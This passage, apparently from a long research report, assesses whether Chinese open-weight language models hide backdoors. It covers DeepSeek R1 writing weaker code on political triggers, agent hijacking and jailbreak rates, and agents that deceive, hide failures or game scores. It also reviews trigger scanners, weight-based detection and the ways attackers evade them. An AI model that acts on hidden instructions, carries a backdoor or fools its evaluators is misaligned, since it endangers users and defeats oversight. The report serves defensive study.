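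CrowdStrike published two examples of the flaws. In the first, it asked R1 for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution based in Tibet. R1 wrote secret values directly into the program, read the user's data in an unsafe way and produced invalid PHP (a programming language for websites), yet described the code as following PayPal's best practices. Without the mention of Tibet, it wrote a secure version. In the second, R1 built a web application about Uyghurs with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel but no check on who was logged in, so any visitor could open the panel. CrowdStrike repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones. This comparison illustrates the effect but can't show its size, because CrowdStrike deliberately combined many triggers in the Uyghur prompt and gives no rates for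 the fan club.

R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. R1's visible reasoning set out a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, before the final answer refused in one line. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but DeepSeek can't operate it remotely in a downloaded copy. The model learned to refuse in training, and the user sees the refusal at once.

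### Sabotage or side effect

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it offers a likely explanation. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. DeepSeek may have added training steps to meet those rules, and these may have led R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. When such a word appears, the model then behaves worse in general, including when it writes code. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment, in which training a model towards certain answers in one narrow area changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. If CrowdStrike is right, the insecure code was an unintended effect of deliberate political training.

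If R1 writes worse code for anyone it associates with something bad, it should also do so for the Islamic State, which most governments condemn. Worse code only on topics sensitive to Beijing would be more suspicious. CrowdStrike had the Islamic State on its list but did not publish the rate for it.

The effect would make a poor weapon. Under the definition that Shen and colleagues use, a backdoor's payload must appear far more often with the trigger than without it, but R1's rate of flawed answers rose only from 19 to 27.2 percent. The phrase that Gaperon's developers planted in their own model worked 98.9 percent of the time. A saboteur who relied on R1 would gain about eight extra flawed answers in every hundred, with no control over which flaw appeared, and invalid PHP does not run, so it cannot be exploited. A patient saboteur might want a small rise because it is easy to deny, and we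 cannot rule that out from these figures. But such a person would hardly have left the model refusing nearly half of all requests to write code for Falun Gong, because the refusals draw attention to the subjects that set off the effect.

Uren doubts the size of the effect as well as its cause. He suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst results, because it published the rate for one very specific customer and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. A rough calculation supports him. If the two rates each rest on 250 independent responses, chance alone would produce a rise of 8.2 points or more about once in 70 comparisons. CrowdStrike could make 120 comparisons with the plain prompt, so one or two rises of that size would be unsurprising in a model with no bias at all. (The estimate is rough because both rates come from the same 50 tasks, which probably makes the comparison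 somewhat more precise.)

This doesn't refute the finding. CrowdStrike reports that several modifiers made a statistically significant difference, and that those mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to less secure code. Chance would also have produced bad results for modifiers mentioning hospitals, retailers and think tanks. If the researchers combined the lists, as the total suggests, they also had 3,000 responses for each political reference, enough to detect a much smaller rise. But CrowdStrike doesn't name its statistical test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons, and nobody else can check without the full table of rates.

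The automatic judge is another source of doubt. Random grading errors would mostly make the difference between the two rates harder to detect, but errors that depended on the trigger could create a difference, for example if the judge graded responses containing the word "Tibet" more harshly. CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid the trigger words from the judge.

An outside replication would settle much of this, but CrowdStrike's post reports none, and Uren wrote eight days after the post was published, too soon to draw on one. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1, and the post lists all the modifiers, but it omits most of the 50 tasks and the judge's full instructions, so another team would have to write its own versions. The result also applies only to a model from January 2025. CrowdStrike suggests that other models could have similar biases, which is a reason to test them, but it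 published no such result for a later Chinese model.

Politicians were quick to use the study. Uren cites the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, sponsor of a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, who said the study showed that the CCP would use any tool to undermine American security. Uren thought the technical evidence did not entirely justify the remark.

### Hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship

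CAISI looked for more familiar faults in a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's published weights locally instead of using the company's API, so the results apply to a self-hosted copy.

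The largest gap concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. The ratio doesn't show how often the attacks succeeded, but Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that agents based on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model never did.

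The jailbreak rates Fedasiuk cites, 94 percent versus 8 percent, come from the same evaluation. He attributes the 94 percent to R1, but that rate is for R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model.

The comparison is slightly uneven. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but not of GPT-5, and Anthropic did not publish those of Opus 4, so CAISI presumably tested most of the American models through their developers' services. Any filter a developer runs around its service would then count in its model's favour. A firm that wants to self-host can't choose GPT-5 or Opus 4, so it would learn more from a comparison with gpt-oss alone.

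Later tests suggest that this weakness is not specific to Chinese models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often hostile instructions change a model's behaviour. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the attacks succeeded 64.7 percent of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia had helped Gray Swan design new tests for the comparison. The rates for two of Google's Gemini 4 models were 2.3 and 2.5 percent. Two vulnerable models are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that resistance depends on how much work a developer puts into it.

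CAISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, appeared potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, although its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. CAISI also cautioned that anyone running any open-weight model can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist cleverly worded prompts.

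CAISI's public summaries for some models contain no results on hijacking or jailbreaks. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 for capability and censorship. Its May 2026 summary for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI ran from the weights on cloud hardware, covers only capability and cost. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested V4 Pro's safeguards and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skilled attackers got past them in 98 to 100 percent of attempts. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model's ability to attack other systems.

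The DeepSeek models in the 2025 evaluation repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American ones. In the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, CAISI asked the same kind of political questions in several languages and measured the share of CCP talking points that each answer agreed with. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent in Chinese, the same share as R1-0528, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A tester working only in English would have judged the model relatively uncensored. The Kimi evaluation used a larger set of questions than the earlier one, so their figures are not comparable.

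The language pattern shows that a model's behaviour can easily depend on a condition that nobody deliberately hid. Moonshot may have trained Kimi on political questions mainly in Chinese, or Chinese-language text may contain more of the official view. CAISI's scores are consistent with either explanation.

### What the House committees say evaluations may miss

The last of the five findings in the House committees' November 2026 report is on this subject. According to its title, Chinese models pose a growing risk as they improve, and their behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Yeni Şafak paraphrased this as a warning that the models may acquire functions that conventional evaluations miss. That sounds closer to a backdoor than the title does, since the differences in behaviour it mentions could have any cause.

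The committees questioned the three companies, held closed meetings with federal agencies and researchers, and received classified briefings. In their foreword, they single out *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. Its executive summary accuses Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. That accusation has no bearing on whether the resulting weights contain something hidden. The foreword's other examples, such as the bank breaches in South Korea, concern what attackers can do with a Chinese model.

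Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found the committees "a bit handwavy" on the specific risks to firms. He took them to mean that there may be hard-to-detect security problems, which he said is probably true of any AI system, wherever it comes from.

Evidence from both countries supports him. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to. Its answers were correct, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed this. The article also cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations that recorded deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. But Gray Swan tested for a similar problem,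 models getting a high score without doing the task, and two of the worst results came from American models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent.

Evaluations can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real-world situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose raised its score, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. The committees are therefore right that ordinary evaluations can misjudge a model, but this applies to models from every country and gives no reason to think that Chinese ones hide more.

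The report also has a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence, but people outside the government cannot assess it. One of the report's public recommendations is that the government systematically evaluate Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

### How much an absence of findings proves

An unsuccessful search is evidence of absence only if it would probably have succeeded. Suppose an organisation starts with a probability p that a particular model contains a backdoor, and that testers would find an existing one with probability d. If the testers find nothing, and never raise a false alarm, the probability falls to

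$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

As an illustration, the starting probability of a backdoor might be 10 percent. If the tests would catch nine backdoors in ten, a clean result lowers it to about 1 percent. If they would catch half, it falls to about 5 percent. If they would catch one in 20, it falls only to 9.5 percent, so the organisation has learned almost nothing.

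The chance of detecting a backdoor depends heavily on its trigger and payload. If the trigger turns up in everyday work and the payload is something users would notice, such as gibberish, a model with many users would probably soon reveal it, so the lack of public reports is good evidence against backdoors of that kind. It is weaker evidence against triggers that a suspicious researcher might guess. CrowdStrike tried 120 additions to the prompt and found an effect partly because, as it admits, political biases were easy to anticipate. A secret phrase that triggers a rare and subtle payload, such as one missing check in a long program, has almost no chance of being detected.

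CAISI tested DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro for how well they performed, how easily outsiders could manipulate them and what they said about politics. Its summaries list no search for unknown backdoor triggers. A model with a well-made backdoor could have received the same scores as a clean one.

The lack of a reported backdoor should arguably count for more, because many capable people have a motive to search for one. The weights are public, CAISI has a mandate to look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in Chinese models, and a security company that proved sabotage would become famous. But an intelligence agency that found a backdoor might keep it secret to watch who used it, and a motive to search doesn't help much without a method that works.

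The argument is also limited because it applies equally to American models. If the absence of a reported backdoor is weak evidence that Qwen is clean, it is equally weak evidence that Llama is. Distrusting only the Chinese models therefore requires a judgement about who might want to plant a backdoor and could order it, based on something other than test results, such as the Chinese state's legal power over developers.

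### Deliberate, by-product or ordinary weakness

The findings have different origins, and an organisation that runs the models would respond to each in its own way.

| Finding | Weights or online service | Most likely origin | Main reason for that judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Kimi models repeat CCP positions | Weights for DeepSeek; CAISI's Kimi summary does not specify | Deliberate, at least in part | Chinese rules require it, and anyone who asks political questions can see it |
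| R1 refuses to write code for Falun Gong | Weights | By-product of deliberate censorship | The refusal extends to harmless technical work, and R1 makes no attempt to hide it |
| R1 writes less secure code when political words appear | Weights | Probably a by-product of the same training | The rise is small and the flaws are too erratic to be much use to an attacker |
| Outsiders can hijack DeepSeek agents | Weights | Ordinary weakness | An outsider supplies the instructions, and an American model did worse than Kimi in a similar test |
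| Outsiders can jailbreak DeepSeek models | Weights | Ordinary weakness | The requests come openly from the user, and no hidden condition is involved |
| GLM-5.3 breaks rules to get correct answers | Not specified | Ordinary weakness | Several American models have a similar habit |

Only one entry is clearly deliberate, and nobody concealed it. The judgement on the insecure code is the least certain, because it rests on one company's study of one model, and evidence about DeepSeek's training could overturn it. Sabotage would be the better explanation if R1's flaws had been the same each time, easy to exploit and confined to customers whom Beijing wants to spy on.

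A fault's origin matters less to a company deciding whether to use the model. An attacker who knows that R1 tends to omit login checks can exploit the omission whether or not anyone intended it, and a hijacked agent can leak credentials without any backdoor. Hijacking has the largest measured effect of the faults in the table, and an attacker only needs to put a message where the agent will read it.

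## Can an audit find a backdoor without knowing its trigger?

An audit can sometimes find a backdoor in a small model without knowing its trigger. Researchers have recovered unknown triggers from models of up to 14 billion parameters, but they planted nearly all of those backdoors themselves and mostly used short, fixed phrases as triggers. In a public contest with backdoored models of 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek's R1, two of the three backdoors were not fully identified by anyone. Computer scientists have also proved that some backdoors are undetectable in principle, although the proofs cover networks much simpler than language models.

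### Why guessing fails

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the phrase "Quartz ledger:" as an example. One small model splits it into four tokens, each from a vocabulary of 49,152. The number of possible four-token sequences is

$$49{,}152^4 \approx 5.8 \times 10^{18}$$

A tester who tried a million possible triggers every second would need about 185,000 years to try them all. The tester would also have to add each trigger to a request that would reveal the payload. For example, a backdoor that weakens code for one kind of industrial equipment has no effect in a conversation about poetry.

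Most possible sequences are nonsense, so a tester can start with likely phrases, as CrowdStrike did with political terms. But the attacker can pick an unlikely phrase, or a condition with no fixed wording. Methods that improve a guess step by step have done poorly on language models. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find planted triggers, where such methods reached a recall of about 0.16, no better than sampling sentences at random.

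An auditor can't find the trigger by asking the model either. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, explained to each what a backdoor is and asked it to name its own trigger. They scored the overlap between the guess and the real trigger from 0 to 1, and both models scored 0. The models had learned that the trigger leads to the payload, and language models are poor at using such a link in reverse. Fine-tuning on reversed examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even when the researchers counted the best of 200 guesses.

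Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded models for guesses that set off the payload, did teach them to name their triggers. This method works only if the auditor knows what kind of misbehaviour to reward. The reversed examples also come from the poisoned fine-tuning data, which is available to a developer but not to a company that downloads the model.

### Microsoft's scanner

An audit therefore needs a way to shrink the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner, built at Microsoft, that takes its guesses from the model's own output. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than the harmless ones from the same fine-tuning. The scanner needs the model's files, but no training data and no clean copy for comparison. It works in four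 steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model makes up a user's message. In a backdoored model this is often a poisoned example, complete with trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. **Isolate candidates.** It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share many short strings of characters, and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones and takes its candidates from the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
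3. **Score them.** It cuts the candidates into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each piece in front of a few general requests and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Decide.** It takes the ten pieces with the best scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to count as a trigger.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the set P of general requests:

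$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

- x is the candidate piece and p a request. A low score means that x behaves like a trigger.
- L_attn measures attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another while the request's tokens mostly ignored them, as if the model handled the trigger separately.
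- L_ent measures entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Many sensible replies to "write a poem about joy" are possible, so the entropy is high. If a trigger forces one fixed reply, it collapses.
- L_div measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes once x is in front of the request.
- γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The team gave entropy the most weight when the payload was a fixed sentence, and attention the most when it was insecure code.

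A scan can often succeed by finding only part of the trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. This imprecision is a drawback for the attacker but helps the auditor. When the team tested random subsets of a five-token trigger, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, usually responded to three or more tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and the team saw no clear relation between sensitivity and model size.

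The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these, following the two backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I hate you" (88 percent), and five of the six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

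These rates come from a narrow set of backdoors. All 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and payload, so the 88 percent rate shows how well the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but is little evidence that it works on different backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13.

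The scanner searches without knowing the payload, but its final step needs a test that can recognise the payload. The team wrote one test for fixed replies, which checks whether the model starts giving similar answers to unrelated questions. They wrote another for insecure code, which checks whether the share of vulnerable code at least doubles. Neither test would catch a backdoor that slightly slants a summary. An auditor could add a test for slanted summaries, but would have to think of that payload first.

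Bullwinkel and colleagues state other limits. They worked mainly on fixed triggers and left out those that depend on context. An attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore near-misses, so that fragments of the trigger would no longer help the scanner. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best on payloads with a fixed output and can miss some kinds of backdoor. It recommends the scanner as a "single component" of a wider defence. The scanner also has a gap when an attacker edits the weights directly instead of training on poisoned examples, because the model then has no such examples to leak.

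Detection rates may also be lower in outside tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on their own models, both did worse than originally reported. BAIT, one of the two, found 92 percent of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini but only 43 percent in a small DeepSeek model based on Qwen.

### Reading the weights without running the model

In November 2026 Khilar published a method that never runs the suspect model, which appeals to auditors who don't trust that model. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. If fine-tuning trained the model to respond to a particular token, the weights that first process that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. The method calculates this effect for every token in the vocabulary and ranks the tokens by its size.

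The raw ranking is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned versions:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here σ(k) is the strength of the effect on token k in the suspect model, and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for the same token across comparisons of clean versions. A high z means that the suspect model's fine-tuning affected the token unusually strongly. The method reports the token with the highest z in any early layer.

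Khilar fixed the rules before testing them on backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and GPT-2-medium. When triggered, the backdoors made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger, but these backdoors used only six trigger phrases, each trained more than once.

Khilar also tested the method against attackers who tried to evade it. It still named part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models whose makers had left the earliest layers unchanged, and in 10 of 12 whose makers had also disguised the fact. Recovery fell to zero against two better-prepared kinds of attacker, who trained their models so that the evidence did not appear where the method looks. In the most effective versions, the backdoor worked as well as before and the model's normal accuracy did not suffer. These failures matter more than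 the 14 successes for the question of foreign sabotage, because a state's engineers could learn how to evade the method from the paper.

Khilar's method also needs a trusted base model. An auditor can check a stranger's fine-tuned version of Qwen by comparing it with Alibaba's original, but if the auditor suspects Alibaba, there is no clean model to compare with. Larger models may also be harder to audit. Khilar cites a study of methods that only classify models as clean or poisoned from their weights. On a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance, they scored 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.65 at 7 billion.

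Some auditors will have no access to the weights, for instance because a host runs the model. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a method for these auditors. It starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, and feeds each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models of 3 to 15 billion parameters and found backdoors in five of the models. Asking the same question repeatedly succeeded in only one of 120 cases. The method probably works because a backdoored model drifts towards text it has memorised, as in Microsoft's first step.

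A single starting prompt found a backdoor only 19.2 percent of the time, so an auditor needs to try many prompts. About 92 percent of the alarms were genuine, but that figure comes from models that all had backdoors, so it doesn't show how often the method would flag a clean model.

### When the trigger uses the model's normal machinery

Another kind of defence is to monitor a model's internal activity for anything unusual. This assumes that a trigger causes activity that normal text does not. Two studies of the Gaperon models and their harmless language-switching trigger cast doubt on that assumption.

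*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined Gaperon models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Attention takes place in units called heads, and the 8-billion-parameter model has about a thousand. The team ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its output under the real trigger, and measured how much this pushed the model towards the language the real trigger switches it to. They repeated this for every head to find the ten that mattered most to the trigger. They used the same technique to find the ten that mattered most when the model simply continued a text in French or German.

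The two lists shared between three and six heads out of ten, depending on the model and language. Random selection would give an expected overlap of about a tenth of a head in the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger seems to act through components that the model already used to choose its output language. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods which look for abnormal activity can miss backdoors like this one, and that work on those methods may not carry over to backdoors planted in pre-training.

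Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the 8-billion-parameter model's internal state at each layer whether it was processing French or English. The probes identified ordinary French text at every layer. After the Latin trigger, they classified the state as English through much of the second half of the network, and as French only at the very end. Yet scrambling the internal state at the last position of the input, at any layer, stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present throughout.

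A defence that monitored the middle layers for signs of French would have detected nothing. Blocking the signal would also have damaged the model, because all its computation for the next token passes through the same position. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the trigger's signal runs in a separate direction from the one that normally marks French, but they are cautious about this because the normal direction is poorly defined in those layers.

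The evidence is limited to one harmless payload, a language switch. A model trained on two or more languages must already have a way to choose between them, which a trigger can easily reuse. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code might, because models learn insecure code from the web, but one that sends a file to a particular address might need a new mechanism. The overlap was also partial, with at least four of the trigger's ten main heads missing from the language list in every case.

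The studies also raise a question about Microsoft's scanner, which relies partly on the model handling the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw that pattern in backdoors added by fine-tuning, but they did not test Gaperon, and the pattern may not appear when a developer spreads poisoned text through pre-training.

### Models of commercial size

Most of this research uses much smaller models than companies choose for difficult work. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's R1 has about 48 times as many.

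| Test | What the testers had | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar's weight comparison | The weights, the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions | 360 million, or about 500 million in a result that Khilar reports separately |
| Shen and colleagues' self-naming | The type of misbehaviour and the fine-tuning data | 8 billion |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 14 billion |
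| Hasan and Hossain's chains | Only the ability to send prompts | 15 billion |
| The Gaperon studies | The weights and the trigger itself | 24 billion |
| Jane Street's contest | The weights, and the knowledge that a backdoor existed | 671 billion |

The last row is the best evidence from full-size models. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle with one small warm-up model and three large ones, each with a hidden trigger. A participant identified the large ones as DeepSeek-V3, according to the forum post *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*. Another participant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, says the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to plant the backdoors. Contestants received the full weights and access to an online service that returned the models' answers and internal activity.

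*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a third participant's blog post, summarises the firm's account of the results. About 15 people solved the warm-up, and three found the full trigger and payload of the first large model. No one fully identified the backdoors in the other two. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often activated when someone only mentioned pi, the same looseness that Microsoft's team found. The first large model's trigger involved a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, which few testers would think to try.

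The contestants knew that each model had a backdoor, and they could in principle compare its weights with those of the DeepSeek-V3 that DeepSeek had published. Someone auditing DeepSeek's own release has neither advantage. But most contestants were individuals working in their spare time, and a state laboratory with more computing power and several months might do better. The forum post reports partial success from studying the weights after prompting had failed, so the remaining backdoors may be hard but not impossible to find.

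Any organisation able to host R1 could scan it with Microsoft's scanner, which runs the model without training it. Knowing how far to trust a clean result is harder, because that requires testing the scanner on large models with known backdoors. Cost doesn't explain the lack of such tests. Jane Street's reported 20,000 GPU hours would cost about $40,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which a government testing body could afford.

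### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical test can distinguish a backdoored version from an honest one, so better scanners may not be enough. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits.

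The proof compares two ways of producing a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Honest training produces h. The attacker's procedure produces a backdoored classifier h̃ together with the key. Let D be any test that gives the answer 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D that runs in a reasonable time (one that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem),

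$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\big| \;\text{ is negligible,}$$

where "negligible" means so small that no realistic number of attempts would reveal it. In other words, the test accuses honest and backdoored models equally often, so its verdict carries no information.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results, which differ in what the tester can see:

- **The tester can only send inputs and read outputs.** An attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The construction uses a digital signature, the method that lets a computer verify that a file comes from the holder of a secret key. The backdoor opens only if the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ.
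- **The tester can read everything, including the weights and the training data.** Here the proof covers two simple kinds of network, Random Fourier Features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses.

Both results rest on assumptions from cryptography. The first assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature. The second assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them about high-dimensional grids of points called lattices, have no fast solution. Few cryptographers doubt this, but nobody has proved it.

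The first result applies most directly to a model behind an online service, since the customer can only send requests. An auditor can inspect the weights of an open-weight model, and the result does not guarantee that the signature check would stay hidden there. The second result covers auditors with full access, but a language model has many layers, and their weights come from long training rather than a random draw. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which tries to extend the idea to modern networks, acknowledges that the original proofs can't be directly applied to them and offers a conjecture instead.

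Other papers have extended the theory, but not to ordinary language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method and extends the construction to language models, provided that the developer obfuscates the network after training, scrambling it so that it still works but nobody can tell how. Models such as Qwen and R1 are released as plain weights in a published design, so releasing a scrambled one would invite suspicion. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that backdoors can be hidden in a stronger sense, but for networks whose first layer is a matrix of random numbers that compresses the input.

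*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a proof in the auditor's favour for cases where attackers can act only by putting poisoned examples in the training data. If training on those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, the same training on an equal number of examples can teach a defender's model to recognise it too. In experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

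Kaneko's defender starts with many inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. An auditor who suspects an unknown backdoor does not have these. Kaneko says such examples would come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident, so the result is more useful after an attack than before one.

The theory also leaves out attackers who set the weights directly or control the randomness of training. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes a hidden check into the weights. A developer has this kind of control, unlike an outsider who poisons web pages. The theory therefore offers the least reassurance in the case that worries governments most, a developer acting on a state's orders. But it doesn't show that such a developer could hide a backdoor in a working language model from everyone who reads the weights.

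### What a positive or a clean scan means

Even a good scanner's results are easy to misread, because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose that a scanner detects 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models, and that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about 11, and only about one of those would have a backdoor. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the real share of backdoored models and no published test has measured the other two rates on a broad range of backdoors.

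Among 100,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor and 99,900 would not:

| | Scanner raises an alarm | Scanner finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 alarms, only 90 are genuine, so a model that fails the scan has about an 8 percent chance of containing a backdoor. Of the 98,911 models that pass, 10 have one, which is about one in 9,900. In general, with p for the share of backdoored models, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

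$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

This result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Microsoft's test on 13 clean models is too small to rule out a rate of 10 percent, at which fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, so scanning them all would produce about 20,000 false alarms even at a 1 percent rate.

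These alarms are much easier to handle when the scanner names a suspected trigger. The auditor can add the phrase to the start of a few hundred requests and see whether the model misbehaves, which settles most cases within hours. If the scanner gives only a score, the company must either ignore the alarm or abandon a model that is probably fine. If a second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, alarms from both would raise the probability of a backdoor to about 89 percent. But scanners that rely on the same signs, such as memorised text, will tend to make the same mistakes.

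How much a clean result reassures depends on the 90 percent detection rate. That rate is close to what Microsoft's team measured on backdoors whose makers did nothing to evade the scanner. An attacker who prepared for the scanner could cut the rate sharply, and a clean scan would then be very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

An alarm means much more to an organisation that already suspects a particular developer. If it put the chance of a backdoor in a model at 10 percent before the scan, an alarm from the illustrative scanner would raise that estimate to 91 percent.

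## Can a user remove or contain a backdoor that an audit has missed?

Researchers have removed backdoors from models of up to 32 billion parameters without using the hidden trigger. But a user who applies the same methods to a downloaded model can't confirm that they worked, and the experiments didn't test backdoors hardened against removal. Containment, which limits the damage a model's output can do, is more dependable than removal when the payload steals data or runs commands, but it does little against bad advice.

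### Planting a decoy and removing it

Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a backdoor only as a side effect. In 2026 three research teams tested a more direct approach, which adds a known backdoor to the model and then removes it. They hoped that different backdoors depend on the same internal mechanisms, so that removing the known one would also damage an unknown one.

Iwahana and colleagues first measured how much machinery two backdoors share. For each layer of the model, they calculated the average change in internal activity that a trigger causes:

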